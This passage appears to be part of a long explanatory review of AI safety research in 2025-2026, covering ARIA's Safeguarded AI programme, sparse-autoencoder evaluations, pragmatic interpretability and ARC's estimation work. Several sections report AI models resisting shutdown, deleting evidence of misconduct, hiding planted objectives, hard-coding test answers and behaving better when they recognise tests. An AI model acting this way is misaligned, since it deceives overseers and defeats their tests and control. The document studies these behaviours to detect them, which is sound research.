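He hoped to show by the end of the programme that, in at least one narrow field, a system with such a guarantee could outperform existing methods, with benefits potentially worth billions of pounds. His much larger ambition was for rival developers and governments to adopt this way of using advanced AI. He thought they might all find it in their interest if scientists around the world agreed that it was feasible within 15 years and would yield more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

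### What ARIA cancelled

The first change came in the autumn of 2025, when ARIA stopped selecting a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning the programme needed. ARIA had planned to give the organisation £18 million of the programme's £59 million and had set 1 October as the deadline for applications (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), an interview published on 28 November.

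He said that the newest AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities without ARIA's help. He had thought he would probably reject every applicant. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop, and its chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

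In 2026, ARIA made a second change, dropping its next round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and turning to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than offering everyone a general-purpose chat model. The plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, a hypothesis that ARIA says rapid progress had falsified. If people can get a dangerous model directly, offering a safer alternative does not stop them from using the dangerous one.

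Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann set out a revised plan, under which the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. One reason was again the speed of AI progress, and the other was that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

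### A guarantee about software

ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call for further proposals, ARIA asks teams to use AI to build security software and to provide machine-checkable proofs of the software's key properties. According to ARIA (2026), a system with such a proof can behave only as specified, which rules out whole classes of exploit. A separate team tests each system by attacking it.

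The guarantee now mostly covers the software that AI helps to write, rather than the AI system itself. For example, Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. A proof could establish that the firewall lets through only permitted messages. This would make outside attacks harder, including those by a rogue AI, but it would not show that an AI system permitted to send messages will do no harm with them.

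Some of the 2024 plan remains. ARIA is still paying for mathematical languages that can describe power grids, neural networks and ordinary programs, and Ammann wants to extend the work from software to physical systems as the tools improve. Resilience was already a purpose in 2024, when Dalrymple hoped that AI with guarantees would help defend humanity against rogue AI. The 2026 plan does drop the expectation that the world would agree to run its most powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper.

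ARIA announced and explained each change. Ammann added an appendix on the new names, because "Technical Area 2" had meant machine learning in 2024 and now meant applications. In November 2025 the agency said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, which was fair because it had cancelled only the machine learning work by then. By May 2026 it had also given up the vision's planned route to making AI safe, and Ammann openly acknowledged this.

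Neither of her reasons is a finding about the gatekeeper itself. ARIA made the change before anyone had tried to build the full version, which leaves open whether a useful guarantee for a powerful AI agent is possible. Dalrymple's 2024 plan set out to answer three objections: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system could not compete, and that nobody would use it. The programme, which ends in 2027, is now less likely to test the second and third directly.

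The new goal can fail in part, since a verified component may have a flaw or a team may not produce a proof. The proposed benefits are not obviously smaller than before. Ammann is looking for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and £300 million a year forever is worth £6 billion today at a 5 per cent discount rate. But she also plans to revise regularly what counts as ambitious. She expects other people to develop the most important applications after the programme ends, so ARIA could miss every large benefit by 2027 and still say that success lay ahead.

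### Dalrymple's lower estimate of the risk

In January 2026, between the two changes of plan, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Transformer reported that it fell from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. ARIA did not give its director's lower estimate as the reason for giving up its gatekeeper.

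His new estimate rests on his view of current models. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he said that getting a system to behave as a good agent had turned out to be much easier than he had thought. Alfour replied that neither people nor language models have discovered a general concept of goodness. He argued that our moral judgement works only close to familiar experience, and that someone who had found the general concept should be able to describe a strictly better constitution. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Dalrymple recalled a comment from some 14 years earlier, in which he had said he was unworried about AI for a similar reason. He had later retracted it and was now tempted to restore it.

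ARIA's stated reasons for moving to cybersecurity concern how capable AI has become, who can access it and whether countries will agree on how to use it. A model can become more capable without becoming better behaved. ARIA's reasons also suggest more danger in the near future, whereas Dalrymple's estimate suggests less.

The two are partly connected, because he was still running the programme when it began to change. According to the summary of a 2026 interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he no longer believes that the world will coordinate on the safe use of AI, which is close to Ammann's second reason. He now expects formal tools to help well-behaved AI systems prove things to one another and form a defence against rogue ones. He started his own alignment initiative in April 2026, according to the notes to the Your Undivided Attention podcast episode *Have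 we trained AI to lie to itself and to us*.

ARIA did not assume that his optimism was justified. In a plan published a month later, Ammann listed as an open question whether advanced models would stay reasonably steerable through 2030. She said the programme would keep monitoring how well alignment methods held up as models improved.

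## 2025 to 2026: interpretability turns to auditing and debugging

By the end of 2024, researchers could train sparse autoencoders on very large language models, and new designs kept improving reconstruction and sparsity scores. But nobody knew a real model's true features, so nobody could check whether the autoencoders had found them. Casper and Shah had both suggested testing interpretability tools on practical tasks instead. In early 2025, several groups did this with sparse autoencoders and compared them with simpler methods.

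### Recognising a harmful request

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported trying to use them to recognise when a user asks a chat model for something harmful. They compared a probe that could use only a few of an autoencoder's features with a simpler method, a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results.

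The researchers expected a probe that can use only a few readable features to do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar requests, because it should have to rely on what makes a request harmful. A linear probe can exploit any coincidence in its training data, so if the harmful examples happen to be longer, it may learn to detect length.

The researchers trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 requests. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in an alarming passage. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look dangerous.

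The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

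Another experiment showed that the autoencoders were losing information about harmful intent, not just noise. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The probe's score hardly changed on familiar requests but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features did so badly. The autoencoders might have failed to learn the right concepts, or the model might have no simple concept of harmful intent for them to learn. The researchers also came to doubt their prediction, because they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should do best in this comparison.

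The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two kinds of request, because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team fixed this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

The team called the result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. Other groups had also had disappointing results when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them. Based on all these results, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

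### A feature that knew only English

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Two of the researchers also worked on Google DeepMind's test, so the studies are not fully independent.

The researchers tested whether having autoencoder probes as an option would help a hypothetical practitioner who tries several kinds of probe on a task, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. When data was plentiful, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without the option.

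The researchers then tested harder conditions that might favour autoencoders: very few training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage in any of them.

One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who had read the label would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

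Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes, using the strongest activation of each feature anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this method, autoencoders won on 19.6 per cent of tasks instead of 2.2 per cent. But the linear probes in that comparison used only the last word or word fragment. When the researchers let them use the whole text as well, the autoencoders' share fell to 8.7 per cent, so much of the apparent advantage had come from the weak baseline.

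Neither study shows whether an autoencoder's features are real. A linear probe can recognise harmful requests even if the model has no single concept of harm, as in Olah's dog-head example. That doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to block such requests, but it means that when an autoencoder performs worse than a linear probe, this is only indirect evidence against using autoencoders to list a model's features. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

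### High scores, missing features

A more direct test needs activations whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial ones in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They treated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on this data, setting each to the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

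In one version of the experiment, some features were common and others very rare, as in real language models. The rarest occurred about once in 300,000 examples. The reconstructions from all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data, but three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, or fewer than 300 of the 3,200. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

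An autoencoder can get a good score this way because common features matter most for reconstruction. At the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, so ignoring a very rare feature barely lowers the score. But missing that feature could be a serious problem for an auditor, because a model might use its most dangerous features only in rare situations.

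Rarity is only part of the explanation. In another version, all the features were equally common, yet three designs found almost none of them while still explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. One recovered 3 out of 3,200. These designs had learned other directions that reconstructed the data fairly well. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so it was possible to find them.

These results undermine reconstruction and sparsity as measures of progress. In the experiment with rare features, all four designs had the same sparsity target and about the same reconstruction score, yet one found roughly five times as many true features as the others.

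Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on two real language models. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they kept some parts fixed at random values or close to them. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. For making precise edits to what the model says, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

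This comparison is less damning than it first appears. The version that came closest could still move each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which left training some room to find real structure. Versions with completely fixed parts were much worse at reconstruction, scoring about 0.6 instead of 0.85. The researchers presented their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

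### Google DeepMind changes its goal

The most prominent change of goal in the field came in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving up the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the old goal, the new approach and the reasons for the change. The study of artificial features could not have influenced the decision because it came out in February 2026.

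The first reason was that ambitious work, both in the team and elsewhere, had achieved less than the researchers had hoped. They listed obstacles they did not expect to overcome soon. Sparse autoencoders still left a large error, and larger ones kept revealing new concepts that smaller ones had missed. When a researcher disables one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may take over its function. And the models people most wanted to understand now reasoned at length and used tools over many steps, which made their behaviour harder to trace.

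The second reason was that AI models had become more interesting to study. Some recognised when they were being tested or found ways to cheat at tasks, which older models had hardly done. Researchers had also become better at building "model organisms", models that they train to have a known fault so that they can check whether a tool finds it.

The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and it took the possibility of artificial general intelligence in two to five years seriously enough to favour work that would help by then. MIRI had made a similar argument when it moved away from theory. But Google DeepMind's researchers said they would want quick feedback even if they had 20 years, because researchers can easily fail to notice that they are making no real progress.

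In the Google DeepMind team's new procedure, researchers first choose a "North Star", a result that would help with the safety of future systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Olah had used the same phrase for the much more ambitious goal of a model that could be shown never to lie. The researchers then choose a proxy task on today's models. For example, they could take a current model that behaves differently when tested and try to stop it from doing so.

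The team thinks a proxy task is worth having only if success on it would make researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star. A lie detector that responds only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test set and miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways that a method could succeed on the proxy task without advancing the real goal.

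Researchers should also start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, and develop new methods only if those fail. When exploring without a proxy task, they should stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found.

The team applied this standard to its own earlier work on sparse autoencoders and said it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring reconstruction and sparsity instead of success at tasks. The researchers also no longer believed that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than methods that study its behaviour.

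They called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and said they could not rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. They did not ask others to stop ambitious work, but they thought ambitious projects should have to show results on practical tasks, like any others. They disagreed among themselves about how much undirected basic science the field should do, but thought too many researchers favoured it.

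A project under the new approach fails if its method does not solve its proxy task, but it is much harder for the programme as a whole to fail. The team's scope now includes any work that uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour, and the team can replace a North Star or a proxy task that stops being useful. If none of this work helped to make advanced AI safer, the success of individual projects might hide that for years.

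### Was Gemini resisting shutdown?

One of the team's investigations shows how far the new approach can depart from the old. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

The model did not always comply with the shutdown, which looked like a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and formed the simpler hypothesis that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

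They had explained and fixed a worrying behaviour without examining the model's activations. But the explanation may not hold for every model. According to Google DeepMind, another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same change. The method also depends on the chain of thought being faithful.

### The model that recognised its tests

Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals when they audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model, describes a test with 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and can delete evidence of its own misconduct without anyone finding out.

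Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of the 100 scenarios, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11 per cent. But in more than 80 per cent of them, Sonnet 4.5 said that the situation looked like a test. The result might mean that the model was well behaved, or only that it behaved well when it thought it was being tested.

Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. To make one of their steering vectors, they gave the model one sentence saying that the assistant was being tested and another saying that it was talking with a user. They subtracted the activations at the end of the second sentence from those at the end of the first, which gave a direction that should correspond to being tested. They then pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction while it worked through the scenarios.

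They did this with four such vectors and with ten features from a sparse autoencoder. All fourteen interventions made the model mention tests less often. The strongest also made it misbehave in 8 to 9 per cent of the scenarios, while most of the others caused misbehaviour in 1 to 5 per cent or none. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features by the same amount, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have caused the misbehaviour.

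Anthropic acknowledged that the vectors might combine awareness of being tested with something else, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Subtracting such a mixture would make the model behave worse even if awareness of being tested had no effect on its behaviour. The researchers thought this unlikely, because the sentences they used did not mention good or bad behaviour, but they could not rule it out. They also suggested that the intervention might have impaired the model's reasoning. In one case the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual for it.

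The highest rate is also a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because it is the largest of fourteen results and the researchers had adjusted the intervention's strength to make its effects as visible as possible. The random features matched the strength of the chosen features, but the vectors made from pairs of sentences had different strengths, so the random features are a weaker control for those vectors.

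Suppression had mixed effects on other tests. It raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also genuinely improved on its predecessor. Google DeepMind, which used the case as its main example, went further than Anthropic's results support when it wrote that the tests "weren't measuring alignment" at all.

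Apollo Research, an outside group, also tested the model. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo could not rule out that the low rate of deception it measured was partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

Google DeepMind's researchers were struck by how simple the successful method was. One pair of sentences had produced a better steering vector than the autoencoders the field had spent years on. Autoencoders were still useful for finding features to examine. By comparing autoencoder features before and after training, Anthropic's researchers had found one for fake or suspicious content that became more active in the test scenarios as training went on. Suppressing it in longer conversations made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions.

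### The problem continues in 2026

Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment for another model's system card, and also used interpretability tools to investigate cases where that model left out important information. So at least one developer now audits its models this way before release.

The need for interpretability audits has grown. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations also largely separated tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far, but Anthropic called the trend worth watching.

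More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out that a model can recognise text written by another language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing test scenarios. Steering can partly make up for the lack of realism, as long as researchers can find the right direction to suppress.

### Finding a planted objective

Researchers auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not know in advance what there was to find, so they could not be sure that they had found everything. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded its answers, and trained it not to admit this. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench*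 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This was a more sophisticated version of the game that Olah's team had played with tampered image classifiers in 2019. But auditors could find the objective without understanding anything about the model's internals. Marks and colleagues had planted it partly by training the model on documents that described it, and auditors could search a dataset that contained some of these documents. Google DeepMind noted that some of the winning solutions therefore amounted to "a fancy semantic search", which finds text by its meaning instead of its exact words.

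Semantic search might work well for auditing where such documents exist, but if a model developed its own hidden objective during training, the data would probably not contain a written description of it. Google DeepMind's researchers thought it highly unclear whether the same methods would work in that case, though they considered the study valuable.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

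Testing tools on a single model can also be misleading about which ones work, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, with one model for each combination.

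An AI agent acted as the auditor, so the researchers could repeat each audit 16 times. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most audits it had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
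| Chat, and a second AI that starts many different texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second AI that gets the model to write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a second AI that writes many openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all study the model from outside. Tools that use its internals helped on some of the easier models, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The honesty steering vector made the auditor perform worse because it caused models to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

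Autoencoders did make a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation only when they discussed specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 with an autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the outside tools.

Part of the problem was that the auditor used its evidence poorly. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tool, so the low scores do not show that a model's internals contain nothing useful.

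Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the auditor found 51.3 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warned that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, while a fault that arises in ordinary training could be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well explanations predict a model's behaviour, also questions whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

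The benchmark makes the comparison Casper had asked for, and so far methods that don't use interpretability are ahead. This is consistent with the result with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the tests had become unreliable because the model recognised them. The models in the benchmark had learned to deny their behaviours, but they still displayed them when the auditor found the right situation. Interpretability should matter most when a model behaves well throughout an audit and badly afterwards, which the benchmark was not designed to test.

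### A target for 2027

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to be able to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027.

This is a target for auditing, and it is much less ambitious than Olah's hope of showing that a model will never lie. It has a date but, like OpenAI's promise to solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment, it lacks an agreed measure. People could disagree about what counts as a problem, and calculating the share of problems a tool detects requires knowing how many there are. Benchmarks of planted behaviours are the nearest substitute. On *AuditBench*, the best tool, which did not use interpretability, found the planted behaviour in only 58 per cent of audits.

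Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an audit at that level finds 58 of them and raises no false alarms. Of the 942 models that pass, 42 still have a hidden objective, so the risk among them is about 4.5 per cent, down from 10 per cent before the audit. If the audit finds only 22, as in the hardest group, 8 per cent of the models that pass still have one. Repeating the audit helps only if the second audit can find hidden objectives the first one missed.

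A complete understanding of a network would have given the assurance Olah hoped for about what a model will *never* do. Auditors could have checked every mechanism in the model, including any that no test had activated. In Segerie's example of a model with a secret trigger, an auditor who does not guess the trigger may never see the bad behaviour, but could still find the mechanism that responds to the trigger if they had a full account of the network.

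Google DeepMind's researchers accept that their approach cannot offer this. They think networks have some readable structure that explains the main reasons for their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect it. They believe nearly all the field's successes concern the readable part. They are willing to leave the rest unexplained if they can limit the harm it could do, but they have not yet shown how.

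## 2025 to 2026: ARC adopts a goal that can be tested

Unlike Google DeepMind's team, ARC still wanted explanations complete enough to reveal a hidden plan, although a program would read them instead of a person. In 2025 David Matolcsi, who had recently left ARC, argued that ARC did not know how to find such explanations. Later that year ARC set itself the narrower task of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as by running the network on random inputs.

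### What should an explanation leave out?

Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer thought the plan could work. ARC supported him in writing up the obstacles and presented his posts on its own blog. He put the full plan's chance of success at about zero and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent.

Under the plan, developers would build an explanation of a model while training it. An automatic search would improve the explanation step by step. The search would have only a limited share of the computing power used for training, so it would have to use that power on the right things.

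Matolcsi's main worry was that nobody knew how to direct the search. Some patterns in a network's behavior have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually does, and the deeper reasons lie in American history. The search should treat such a pattern as a brute fact, which Matolcsi called an empirical regularity. But it must not do the same when a model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, because a model that is scheming, and behaves well only to gain power later, would show the same pattern.

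The search could also explain too much. Matolcsi imagined a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the scheming.

One defender of the plan compared the search to ordinary training. By reducing a network's errors, training determines which facts the network memorises and which it derives from a general rule, without anyone having to specify this. A good measure of an explanation's quality might guide the search in the same way. However, training only has to produce a model that performs well. Scheming may not affect performance on the training data, so something other than performance has to direct the search towards scheming and away from everything else that doesn't affect performance.

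Explanations that refer to goals raised a further problem. People explain why a shop has food by saying that competent staff are trying to keep the shelves full. Similarly, an explanation of why the diamond appears on camera could say that a competent AI system is trying to make the camera show a diamond. That would be equally true of a system that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera.

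### A smaller goal and a bolder one

An ARC researcher replied with a personal defence of the work that did not depend on the full plan. The researcher wanted a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, and thought such a framework would very likely be useful for something. Anomaly detection and rare-event estimation would then be test cases for the framework, and ARC could revise them.

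Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting but thought it would face the same problem, because realistic models learn from real data. After discussing this with others, the researcher largely conceded the point, but still expected empirical regularities to become easier to deal with once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

This defence is similar to Richard Ngo's case for interpretability, in which understanding comes first and the uses follow. It may be right, but it weakens the link to the end goal, because a framework that is useful for "something" could count as a success even if it never helped anyone detect a deceptive model.

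ARC had earlier allowed that the value a chess network gives the queen might have no further explanation. But in another reply in 2026, ARC said it expected to explain everything that happens within a fully specified computation, such as how much losing its queen lowers a model's chance of beating a particular opponent. It would accept facts without explanation only when they came from data whose source was unknown, and it would prefer simple ones like "Obama follows Barack" to ones like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

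If ARC is right, choosing what to explain no longer has to be part of the search. The reply acknowledged that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced the new goal and explained the reason for it. ARC had been trying to estimate quantities from their structure, but had no benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough. Random sampling, which means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results, became that benchmark.

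ARC wants to apply the principle to catastrophic outputs that are too rare to show up in samples. Suppose a reliable but slow AI system classifies an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Developers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this directly, but only about three million to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

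The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that something like this is possible for every kind of network. For each kind there should be an estimator, a program that takes a network's weights, an explanation of the network's structure and an error setting ε. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. The estimator has to meet three requirements:

- It takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, or less.
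- Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what that many samples would give.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it reasons from the network's structure.

With ε at 0.01, for example, the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 samples in about the same time.

ARC noticed that an explanation could meet these conditions just by stating the answer. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for many questions about the network, and judges the estimator by its average performance on randomly chosen questions.

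ARC also wants developers to be able to find the explanation. In a stronger version of the principle, finding it takes about as long as training the network. The search might double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small price to avoid a catastrophe.

### Ten numbers

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC illustrates this rule with the prime factors of numbers up to 2³⁰, but the numbers from 1 to 10 are enough to illustrate it.

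Score each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors. The number 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, so it scores −1, while 1 has no prime factors and scores +1. The ten scores are:

+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1

Suppose two people want to estimate the average of ten scores but have time to work out only the first five, which add up to −1. The first person treats the five as a sample and gets −1 ÷ 5, or −0.2. The second uses the mechanistic method, presuming that scores average zero and that knowing one score doesn't help predict the others. This person counts the five unexamined scores as zero and gets −1 ÷ 10, or −0.1. The true average is 0, so the mechanistic estimate is closer, but one case can't show which method is more accurate. If all ten scores had been +1, sampling would have given the correct answer of 1 and the mechanistic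 method would have given 0.5.

ARC accepts that its estimator can do very badly when its presumptions are wrong. But there should then be a structural reason, by the no-coincidence principle, that somebody can add to the explanation. If the explanation included the reason every score had to be +1, the mechanistic estimate would be right without anyone examining the scores.

The restriction is meant to deal with deceptive models. If a model behaves well on every input its developers try, sampling suggests that it behaves well on other inputs too. A mechanistic estimator would need a reason in the model's weights to reach that conclusion.

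Researchers can test the principle on one kind of network at a time by comparing an estimator with sampling. Refuting it in general is much harder, because ARC can always respond to a failure by saying that nobody has found the right explanation yet. Matolcsi gave an example from mathematics, the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture, but ARC's researchers could find no simple reason for it to be true, so ARC was more or less committed to believing that it is false or that everyone has missed the reason.

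### Predicting a network without running it

ARC's main success so far is with the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of these outputs and, in the most common version, replaces a negative sum with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained MLPs with random weights. The paper's program takes the weights of one such network and estimates the network's average output over normally distributed random inputs.

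The program starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of cumulants, which include the means, variances, covariances, and higher-order numbers that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. ARC described this method, called cumulant propagation, in 2022, but found the details that made it accurate enough only after adopting sampling as its benchmark.

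An example shows why the higher-order numbers matter. Let *x* and *y* be independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* and another computes 0.8*x* − 0.6*y*. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After the neurons replace negative values with zero, each output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.

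A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other, so its total has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If the total followed a normal distribution, replacing its negative values with zero would give an average of about 0.33. The true average is 0.28. The total is not normally distributed because it is exactly zero whenever both earlier neurons are inactive, which happens a quarter of the time. Higher-order cumulants can correct errors like this. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, so its total is much closer to normal and the error is smaller.

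For a network with *n* neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only *n*/ε². The proof covers networks of any fixed depth, but it assumes that ε is small enough and that each neuron applies a polynomial to its total instead of replacing negative values with zero.

The researchers tested the more common version with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Their methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many calculations for the same accuracy. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the methods often took longer in practice, because the researchers had not seriously tried to make them run fast.

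The results for rare events matter more for safety. *N* samples give almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/*N*. With about the same amount of computation, ARC could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/*N* to within 30 per cent.

Depth is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the width, and *K* is the highest order of cumulant the program tracks. If *K* is 3 and the width stays the same, going from four layers to 32 would multiply this limit by 512.

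### From random networks to trained ones

A random network has no learned structure for the current method to miss, but training may make particular high-order cumulants large, and the method would ignore them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, which proves nothing about later cases without an inductive step. That step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

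ARC's goal had become more precise, but its test cases had become less like real AI systems. According to the summary of a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, the team moved from work on small language models to theoretical work on simpler, randomly initialised models.

The result also falls short of a worst-case solution. Arb Research's *Heuristic explanations* says that success should allow "worst-case certified" alignment methods. The matching sampling principle is meant to hold for every possible setting of the weights, given the right explanation, but the proof for MLPs covers only the average error over random weights.

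### A network with 432 weights

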